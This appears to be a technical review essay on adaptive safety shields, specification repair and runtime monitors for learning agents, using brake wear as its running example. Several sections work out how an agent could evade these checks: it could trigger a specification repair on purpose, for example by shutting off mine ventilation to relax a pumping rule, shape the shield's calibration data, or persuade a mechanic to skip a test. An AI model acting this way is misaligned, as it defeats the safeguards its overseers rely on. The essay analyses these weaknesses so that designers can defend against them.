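In one test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of slipping. Without a shield, 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. The adaptive shield reduced this to zero, but the reward fell from 9.6 to 5.1. In another test, the agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well, and the adaptive shield reduced unsafe episodes from 99.2% to about 4%. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the agent was about as safe but earned more than twice the reward.

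The researchers say they assume a static environment, so the method never discards old counts. Suppose the vehicle has driven fast 10,000 times on new tyres without slipping, and the tyres then wear until they slip 2% of the time. After another 1,000 fast steps with 20 slips, the pooled estimate is 0.18%. Even a 95% Hoeffding interval for this one probability reaches only about 1.5%, so the shield would still exclude the true value of 2%.

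*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* relies on a stricter version of the same assumption. In one example, the shield computes a train's guaranteed braking rate from bounds on its unknown braking characteristics. Observations may only tighten these bounds, so that new knowledge never makes a certified state uncertified. This is sound if the unknowns are fixed, but a shield that established a minimum of 3.9 m/s² when the brakes were new would keep that minimum even after wear had reduced the actual rate to 2 m/s².

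A method in the same work could help. When a train runs on a track of unknown slope, the bound on the slope's effect loosens as the train moves away from where the slope was last measured, at a rate proportional to the train's speed. The paper does not apply this method to brake wear, but a designer could similarly lower the assumed minimum braking rate with every hard stop since the last brake test.

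In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn the system's dynamics with a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Their shield accepts the agent's action only if a backup controller could then return the system to a known safe set with high probability. They assume that this controller and set are available from the start. If the agent wears out the brakes that the backup controller relies on, a better dynamics model may predict the failure but cannot make the backup controller work again.

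### Repairing the specification

All these shields revise numbers within a fixed safety requirement. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, also revise the requirement. They start from a GR(1) specification. Their main example, a pump in a mine, has two guarantees and two assumptions:

- *Guarantee 1*: if the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
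- *Guarantee 2*: if methane is present, the pump is off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.
- *Assumption 1*: after two consecutive steps of pumping, the water is no longer high.
- *Assumption 2*: high water and methane never occur together.

If high water and methane do occur together, the guarantees demand opposite actions and the original shield has no defined behaviour. An *environment checker* compares each step with the assumptions. When it detects a violation, the system pauses the agent's normal operation and starts a repair:

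1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they permit the observed run.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether any strategy can still secure all the guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield and the repair ends.
3. Otherwise, the tool produces a *counter-strategy*, which shows how the environment could force a failure.
4. The learning program weakens the guarantees so that this behaviour no longer counts as a failure. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until some strategy can succeed, and the tool then computes the new shield.

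In the mine, the repair drops assumption 2. The guarantees now conflict, so one of them has to be weakened. Georgescu and colleagues judge running the pump when methane is present to be the greater danger, so guarantee 1 becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs at the next step". An exception to guarantee 2 would also have removed the conflict, so this choice does not follow from logic alone.

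They prove that a repaired specification has four properties:

- The observed run satisfies the new assumptions.
- Some strategy secures the new guarantees in every environment that satisfies the new assumptions.
- Every run that satisfied the old assumptions satisfies the new ones.
- Every run that satisfied the old guarantees satisfies the new ones.

They conclude that the state the system has already reached is in the new safe region, so the agent can continue without getting stuck.

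### Tests of specification repair

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in environments that satisfied the original assumptions, then tested them in environments that did not. In the mine, methane and high water could now occur together. The other environment was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must never run out of oxygen. The specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step underwater, but in the tests it fell by two once the supply had dropped from its maximum of 64 to 48. In their example, the repair removed the broken assumption and two of the guarantees about rescuing divers, but kept the guarantee about oxygen.

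| Environment and controller | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine: learning agent, no shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| Mine: learning agent, static shield for both guarantees | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| Mine: learning agent, adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |
| Mine: fixed controller, repaired in advance | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| Seaquest: learning agent, static shield | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
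| Seaquest: learning agent, shield repaired in advance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 76 |
| Seaquest: learning agent, adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | 59 |

The adaptive shields matched the safety of controllers whose designers knew about the change beforehand. In Seaquest, two methods that train agents to respect constraints, without blocking any actions, also scored 1.00, but earned rewards of only 20 and 22. In the mine, both scored 0.01.

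In the mine, a score of 1.00 meant that the agent satisfied the repaired guarantees, and in Seaquest it meant only that the oxygen never ran out. An agent could therefore score 1.00 without meeting every original requirement. This standard is reasonable for a change that nobody could prevent, since no controller could have met both of the mine's original guarantees, but it is less reasonable if the agent caused the change.

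### How an agent could loosen its own rule

Georgescu and colleagues do not discuss agents that cause violations, so this argument is an inference from their method. Weakening the assumptions in a repair makes the shield prepare for more possibilities, which shrinks the safe region and gives the agent less freedom, but weakening the guarantees gives the agent more freedom. An agent that can break an assumption therefore has a reason to do so if the resulting repair relaxes a guarantee that was limiting its reward.

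The repaired pump rule is itself state-triggered, because it applies only when there is no methane. In the experiment, running the pump costs four times as much at the high electricity tariff as at the low one. Suppose the agent also controlled the mine's ventilation. It could prompt the repair by switching off the fans when the water was high and letting methane build up. Afterwards, it could let methane build up whenever electricity was expensive, so that the rule didn't require it to pump. This would benefit the agent if the savings exceeded the penalty for high water.

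For the vehicle, a repair could recreate the original loophole exactly. By the time the checker detects the worn brakes, at 4.25 m and 7 m/s, no strategy can avoid a collision. The repaired specification must be achievable from that state, so the repair has to relax the guarantee against collisions, for example to "no collision if the brakes deliver 4 m/s²", a condition the agent has already made false.

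The four properties don't include restoring a guarantee once conditions improve. With new brakes, the original assumption would hold again, but the specification would stay relaxed unless the designer added a way to reverse repairs to it. Several violations could therefore loosen the specification step by step.

The experiments could not have shown this behaviour. Methane in the mine came and went at random, whatever the agent did. In Seaquest, the submarine's diving brought the oxygen down to 48, but nothing special happened at that level during training, so the agent could not learn that reaching it would change the rules. An agent that kept learning through repeated repairs could learn this, but whether it would is untested.

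### Harm before detection

A checker detects a broken assumption only after the environment has violated it. In the mine, one step with both hazards may do no damage, but the vehicle may crash the first time it brakes hard with badly worn brakes.

A shield that keeps a safety margin has time to react to gradual wear. Suppose the brakes can initially decelerate at 4.0 m/s² and each hard stop reduces this by 0.001 m/s². The shield assumes 3.5 m/s² and revises this figure when it measures less than 3.9 m/s². The warning comes after about 100 hard stops, and the margin lasts for another 400. This works as long as the brakes cannot lose the whole remaining margin between two measurements, which could happen if they overheat on a single descent.

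The repair also takes time, and Georgescu and colleagues note that the repeated exchange between the learning program and the synthesis tool can become a bottleneck for large specifications. A simulator can be paused until the result is ready, but a vehicle at 8 m/s travels another 8 m for each second of delay. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) addresses a related delay, in which a digital filter can act only at intervals. It enlarges the unsafe set so that the system cannot reach the original set within one interval. This gives the filter time to intervene, but if the model overestimates the brakes, the original unsafe set was already too small.

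Updating the shield more often does not reliably make the agent safer. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a test in which the agent must avoid another plane. With a shield update every 250 episodes, 12.9% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0% with an update every 2,000. In the test near a gravity well, more frequent updates did help, with 0.0% of episodes unsafe at the 250-episode interval and 8.2% at the 2,000-episode interval.

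Even with a current model, a shield can miss damage that develops beyond its planning horizon. On the risky road, a shield that planned 75 steps ahead left the rate of unsafe episodes at 40.1%, while one that planned 100 steps ahead reduced it to zero. Brakes wear over far more steps than that, so a shield with either horizon would respond only after the wear had occurred, however accurately it measured the brakes.

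Some violations never trigger a repair, because no finite run can break a liveness assumption. Georgescu and colleagues therefore let the checker warn if methane has not cleared for a long time, but the warning does not start a repair. The robot that parks in another robot's way would cause at most such a warning.

### Data that the agent shapes

Conformal prediction normally requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that the past errors and the next one would be equally likely in any other order. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* acknowledges that this fails when an agent acts, because its policy changes which states and actions occur. The method therefore uses adaptive conformal prediction and takes its calibration data from the current episode. It collects these data during the first 100 steps of each episode, without applying the conformal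 margin. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) likewise uses a learned reachability filter's recent errors to adjust when the filter intervenes.

Controlling the overall error rate does not control errors in the situations that matter most. Suppose that 20 of the vehicle's 1,000 steps are hard braking, and that the model predicts gentle driving well but still predicts hard braking as if the brakes were strong. It could be wrong at all 20 of those steps and still meet a permitted failure rate of 2%. The margin Γ may not reflect these errors either. If only the largest of the last 100 errors came from hard braking, the 99th smallest came from gentle driving, so the largest has no effect on Γ. More gentle driving would make the shield less cautious about hard stops. The agent could cause this without intending to, since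 its ordinary driving determines the mix of gentle and hard braking steps.

An experiment with learned probabilities shows a milder form of this effect. In the aircraft test, the adaptive shield allowed slightly riskier behaviour than the shield with the true probabilities, and the agent received slightly more reward. The researchers explain that the agent visited high-reward states more often, which narrowed the intervals for those states and made them look safer than less familiar ones. The shield then kept the agent on an imperfect route, even where a safer one might have existed. The agent's reward had influenced what the shield treated as safe, although the environment never changed.

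*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* guards against one version of this problem by preventing its agent from using measurements selectively. The agent may learn how to combine measurements into bounds, but it must decide without seeing the measured values, and it cannot use the same measurement in two control cycles. Otherwise, it could measure the brakes several times and keep only the most favourable result. However, the proof holds only if the brakes stay the same while the measurements accumulate.

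### Limiting what a repair may change

One reply to the argument about loosened rules is to let repairs weaken only the assumptions. For the vehicle, the new assumption would be that the brakes deliver between 2 and 4 m/s², and the guarantee against collisions would stay the same. The safe region would shrink to that of the robust shield, so an agent that had worn out its brakes would have to drive more slowly. This removes the reward for causing a violation. But sometimes, as in the mine, no strategy can keep every guarantee, and the designer needs a fallback, such as stopping work and evacuating the miners.

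A less restrictive option is to fix a core set of guarantees that no repair may change. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* does not let any part of its safety condition change as knowledge accumulates. In Seaquest, a designer could protect the oxygen guarantee and leave the rescue guarantees open to repair. The four properties alone do not ensure this, because they don't protect any particular guarantee. Even with a fixed core, an agent could escape its other guarantees by causing violations, and the core would need a fallback for states where it cannot be satisfied.

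Human approval could cover the remaining guarantees. Georgescu and colleagues log each repair in readable form, listing the broken assumption, the current state and the guarantees removed. A reviewer could accept or reject the changes if the system could wait safely. The Seaquest log does not show what the agent did beforehand, so the reviewer could not tell from it whether the agent had caused the violation.

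The repair could also depend on whether the agent caused the violation. Relaxing the pumping rule would be reasonable if the methane came from a natural gas pocket. But if the agent had switched off the fans, the original rule could stay in force and the agent would be responsible for breaking it. This test should affect only the guarantees, because the assumption about the brakes has to change once they are worn, whether or not the agent wore them out.

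The counterfactual comparison described earlier could test this by checking whether a default policy would also have broken the assumption, but only if the causal model includes whatever caused the violation. A repair begins when the model has proved wrong, so the model may lack that cause. If it leaves out wear, the comparison would again clear the agent, and the repair could then relax the rule.

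## Can the assumptions themselves be protected?

A designer can protect an assumption by making the controller maintain it, by checking it while the system runs, or by treating any departure from it as a failure. Each method stops some of the ways an agent could make a guarantee lapse, but also relies on some further fact that the agent must be unable to change.

### Making upkeep part of the guarantee

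The vehicle's original shield assumed that the brakes always deliver 4 m/s². Suppose the designer adds the braking strength b to the state, alongside distance and speed. As before, a hard stop weakens the brakes by up to 0.001 m/s², and braking at 1.5 m/s² or less causes no wear. The shield must now keep v² ≤ 2bd for the current b, and keep b at or above 2 m/s².

The first guarantee would already prevent the crash with worn brakes, because the shield would require more distance as b fell. But it would let the agent wear out the brakes, leaving the vehicle less able to cope with surprises. If a crate falls 9 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² stops the vehicle in time, but at 2 m/s² it hits the crate at 5.3 m/s. The floor turns part of the old assumption into a requirement on the controller. Non-conflict is a weaker requirement, since the strategy only has to leave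 the environment able to satisfy its assumptions.

The table shows whether the vehicle may coast for half a second at 8 m/s:

| Current b | Distance before and after | v² | 2bd after coasting | Does the floor permit a hard stop? | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 12 m, 8 m | 64 | 64 | Yes | admits |
| 3 m/s² | 12 m, 8 m | 64 | 48 | Yes | blocks |
| 2 m/s² | 25 m, 21 m | 64 | 84 | No | blocks |

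In the last row, the vehicle would have 21 m left after coasting, but a gentle stop needs 21.3 m. A hard stop would still avoid the obstacle, but it would take b below the floor. An agent that brakes late and hard therefore uses up an allowance of 2,000 hard stops, and must then drive so that it never needs another until a workshop renews the brakes.

The two guarantees can conflict. Suppose a crate falls 18 m ahead of a vehicle that has reached the floor. A hard stop would take 16 m and avoid the crate, but it would break the second guarantee. The designer would have to give priority to avoiding collisions, and could raise the floor to 2.1 m/s² to keep 100 emergency stops in reserve.

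The shield also needs an accurate value for b. Gentle braking does not show how strongly the brakes could slow the vehicle at full force, so a cautious driver may not notice that they have weakened. Counting hard stops gives a lower limit on b, but only if no stop reduces b by more than 0.001 m/s².

### Finding the variable that is missing

A designer can add brake strength to the state only after realising that it matters. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) study how an agent can discover such a variable from experience. In their setting, the environment permanently switches to different transition probabilities once the agent's history contains a certain pattern, and the agent cannot see whether it has switched. They contrast this with older models in which the hidden factor changes independently of the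 agent or stays fixed throughout a task.

In one test, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four gene sites and a medicine. At each step, a patient's symptoms worsen with probability 0.75 until the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order. After that, they improve with probability 0.75. The method represents the unknown pattern as an automaton and adds the automaton's current state to the agent's observations. It starts with an automaton that never predicts the switch.

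The method corrects this automaton with *markers*, events that can happen only before the switch or only after it. A worsening symptom shows that the switch has not happened yet, and a spontaneous recovery shows that it has. Whenever a marker contradicts the current automaton, a solver computes the smallest automaton consistent with all the episodes that have produced such contradictions.

Corazza and colleagues prove that the automaton eventually classifies every possible history correctly and that the agent's policy becomes optimal. They tested the method in the therapy environment and in a traffic signal environment where the switch increases congestion. In both, it recovered the right pattern and matched an agent that knew the pattern from the start. A standard learner without memory failed to trigger the beneficial switch in 58% of the therapy episodes.

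The proof requires a single permanent switch and reliable markers, which the designer has to supply. It also requires the agent to keep trying every action, so the agent triggers the change repeatedly, in fresh episodes. This is easy in a simulator, but on real roads it would mean wearing out one set of brakes after another. Gradual wear is also hard to represent, because an automaton that counts to 1,000 hard stops needs 1,001 states, and the solver's encoding then has about a million transition variables per type of event.

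None of these experiments included a shield. In the therapy task, the agent used what it had learned to cause the switch, which was the right thing to do there. If the switch instead weakened a safety guarantee and raised the reward, the same knowledge would help the agent cause it. The designer would therefore also have to give the automaton to the shield.

### Checking the model while the system runs

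A mechanism missing from the model may still show up in measurements. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a 2016 method that turns a proved model into a monitor that checks during operation whether the real machine follows the model.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains the logic. Before deployment, engineers prove that every state the model can reach from a permitted starting state is safe. At run time, the monitor takes two measured states and tests whether the model allows a transition from the first to the second. If it does, and the first was a permitted starting state, the proof shows that the second is safe.

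Half a second of full braking should slow the vehicle from 8 m/s to 6 m/s, so a reading of 7 m/s fails the test. A failed test proves only that the model was wrong about that step, not that the vehicle will crash or that it can still stop.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend ModelPlex to uncertain sensors and imprecise actuators, and prove what a fallback controller can recover. If a learned controller makes a choice that the model forbids, the monitor catches it before it reaches the actuators, and the fallback replaces it without any loss of safety. But the monitor can detect a mismatch between the model and the physics only through its effects. The theorem for this case assumes that the fallback takes over at the start of the violation, before the monitor could have detected it, and that the physics follows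 the model while the fallback acts. Mitsch and Platzer point out that a program can be halted after an error, whereas a physical system cannot go back and try something else.

Worn brakes violate both conditions. By the time of the reading, the vehicle has already braked too weakly for half a second, and its fallback is to keep braking with the same brakes.

A useful fallback needs an independent mechanism and enough room to use it. Suppose the vehicle has an emergency brake that delivers 2.5 m/s² and that ordinary driving does not wear down. If the main brakes fail completely at 8 m/s, the vehicle travels 4 m before the monitor reacts and another 12.8 m under the emergency brake. The shield must therefore keep 16.8 m clear, instead of 8 m, so that the vehicle can still stop in time.

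*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) presents a check that can intervene before the model has clearly failed. Its reachability analysis assumes that the unmodelled forces at each state stay within a bound. New measurements update the probability that the bound holds at the current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even when the robot is well inside the computed safe region.

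Fisac and colleagues also prove that the bound need not be right everywhere. The safety function gives every state a margin, and a system must pass through every value in between to get from a larger margin to a smaller one. If the bound is right at all states with one particular margin, the safe controller can stop the system there. Checking a whole set of states was too slow for real-time use, because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points. In their experiments, they therefore checked only the current state, which gives a weaker, local guarantee.

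They tested the check on a small quadrotor that was learning to follow a path up and down. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan that blew at it from the ground. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the controller detected the discrepancy near the floor and kept the quadrotor higher for the rest of the flight.

The fan's effect was stronger nearer the ground, so the controller had an early warning and somewhere to retreat to. A vehicle with worn brakes can't retreat from the fault, because the fault is in the vehicle itself. Fisac and colleagues suggest giving recent measurements more weight when conditions change slowly, which would help with gradual wear as long as the vehicle brakes hard often enough to measure it.

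### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Many newer robots plan with a learned *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how these numbers will change. Such a network can predict a safe outcome in a situation its training data did not cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of the danger zones. The model predicted that a car entering that zone would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions would not detect the danger.

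The UNISafe method treats entering a situation where the world model is unreliable as a failure, just like a crash. It detects such situations when an ensemble of networks makes strongly differing predictions of the next latent state. The method uses recorded runs to set the threshold for disagreement, so that familiar transitions seldom exceed it. Reachability analysis then finds the states from which the robot can still avoid both kinds of failure.

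This changes the guarantee from "not A, or G" to "A and G", where A is the assumption that the environment follows the model. A departure from the model now counts as a loss, so an agent gains no freedom by causing one, as long as the ensemble's disagreement reveals it.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The results come from 1,000 random starting positions:

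| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with ordinary randomness counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but intervened far more often. The cruder uncertainty measure in the last row prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower, and UNISafe again had fewer failures than a filter that covers only known failures. They acknowledge that a model can be wrong about a familiar transition, and they assume that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation.

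Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* what happens when that assumption fails. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's members disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, because they had all learned from the slower car. UNISafe intervened too late and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures how far the predicted latent state was from the one inferred from the next image. It then rates an action by the least safe latent state within a certain radius of the next prediction. The radius grows when recent errors have been large. In one hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin while the world model received outdated images. Their filter rescued twice as many of the throws that would otherwise have failed as the best competing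 filter did.

The accompanying theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius but does not cover crashes. With the settings for their simulated robot arm, there is at least a 95% chance that the error exceeds the radius on at most 30% + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. For 100 steps the limit is 47%, and one badly timed error may be enough for a crash. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees. The method was fast enough for the slippery zone, where the errors began well before the obstacle, but worn brakes cause no error until the vehicle brakes.

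A latent safety filter must treat two situations alike if the encoder gives them the same latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) examine this limit in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, and define the *overlap* as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. They prove that if a filter treats everything in a cell alike and blocks every recorded unsafe transition, the share of safe transitions it blocks is at least as large as the overlap.

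Camera images of the road do not show brake wear, so stops with new and worn brakes can fall into the same cell. If a cell contains 95 safe stops with new brakes and 5 crashes with worn ones, the filter can exclude the crashes only by refusing all 100. If the designer recorded only new brakes, the cell contains no crashes that would make the filter refuse anything in it. In a navigation task, Mootz and colleagues found that safe and unsafe cases overlapped least when they used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. But they also prove that no encoder can recover information missing from the observations.

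Their filter limits the probability of accepting a hazard, assuming that new hazards resemble those used for calibration. To turn this into a limit on the probability of leaving the recoverable states, they also assume that the backup policy keeps working from those states. Brake wear could undermine both assumptions.

### Where the regress could end

All these methods expand what the system models or measures, and each addition depends on something else staying fixed. The shield with a variable b relies on a loss of 0.001 m/s² per hard stop. An agent that brakes repeatedly on a long descent may overheat the brakes and lose ten times as much at each stop. The designer can add temperature to the state, but the shield then relies on a thermometer that the heat may damage.

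The developers of these methods do not discuss this regress, but its general form follows from how they use models. A model describes how some variables change, given parameters that it treats as constants. If the agent can change a parameter, the designer can turn it into a variable and add a law for how it changes. That law has parameters of its own. The regress ends at parameters that none of the agent's available actions can affect. No proof within the model can show that the regress has ended, because the model treats those parameters as constant whatever the agent does.

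The evidence must therefore come from outside the model, and it can be good. For example, a vehicle that can only accelerate, coast and brake cannot tamper with a sealed emergency brake, and a mechanic can test that brake every month. The last assumption is then about what the agent can reach, which engineers can limit by design. That limit is much harder to establish for an agent that can write software, spend money or persuade the mechanic to skip the test. Extra layers are still worthwhile even then, because the agent has to find a longer chain of effects that benefits it.

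### The proposal for verified world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes assurance of this kind for AI systems in general. A world model describes the system's environment, a safety specification defines acceptable behaviour, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In this proposal, the world model can be any mathematical description, not just a neural network. It should include all the AI system's future effects that matter to the specification, and overestimate them where feasible. A vehicle model that omits brake wear would fail this requirement, but a verifier working from that model could not detect the omission.

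*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Part of reality is also unknown. For example, a related proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, which the speaker thinks would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker would rather list the specific threats and examine each one directly. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, data on starting conditions would rarely be accurate enough for strong guarantees.

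The proposal does not require a complete model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states that the necessary detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. A cautious model can also cover causes that nobody has identified, as the robust shield's braking range of 2 to 4 m/s² did, but this does not explain how the designer knows that 2 m/s² is low enough. Relying on a cautious model is more convincing for a vehicle approaching an obstacle, where one number captures most of what matters, than for synthetic DNA, where nobody knows which quantities to bound. Threat modelling has a similar weakness, since a designer who has not thought of brake wear will not list it as a threat.

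Supporters also reply that the limited use of formal methods so far is a poor guide to the future, because AI will make the mathematics easier and stronger adversaries will make it more necessary. AI has since become very good at proofs, but making a proof easier to produce does not make the model it relies on more accurate. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, expects that as verification grows, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. People will then have to audit these with particular care.

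The thesis belongs to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British research programme that Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. One of its original aims was to demonstrate quantitative safety guarantees for AI in physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan for a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects continue. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann also thinks it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

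ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they do not confirm the critics' objection. But they mean the programme will produce less evidence about physical environments, where the objection is strongest. Engineers design software and can model it closely. Ammann cites formally verified components that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Nobody has a comparable model of roads, weather or other drivers.

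For physical control, which remains one of the thesis's possible applications, Ammann envisages a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify as a single system. One type of specification in the thesis would limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Like the causal rules, it would have to start its comparison before the brakes began to wear.
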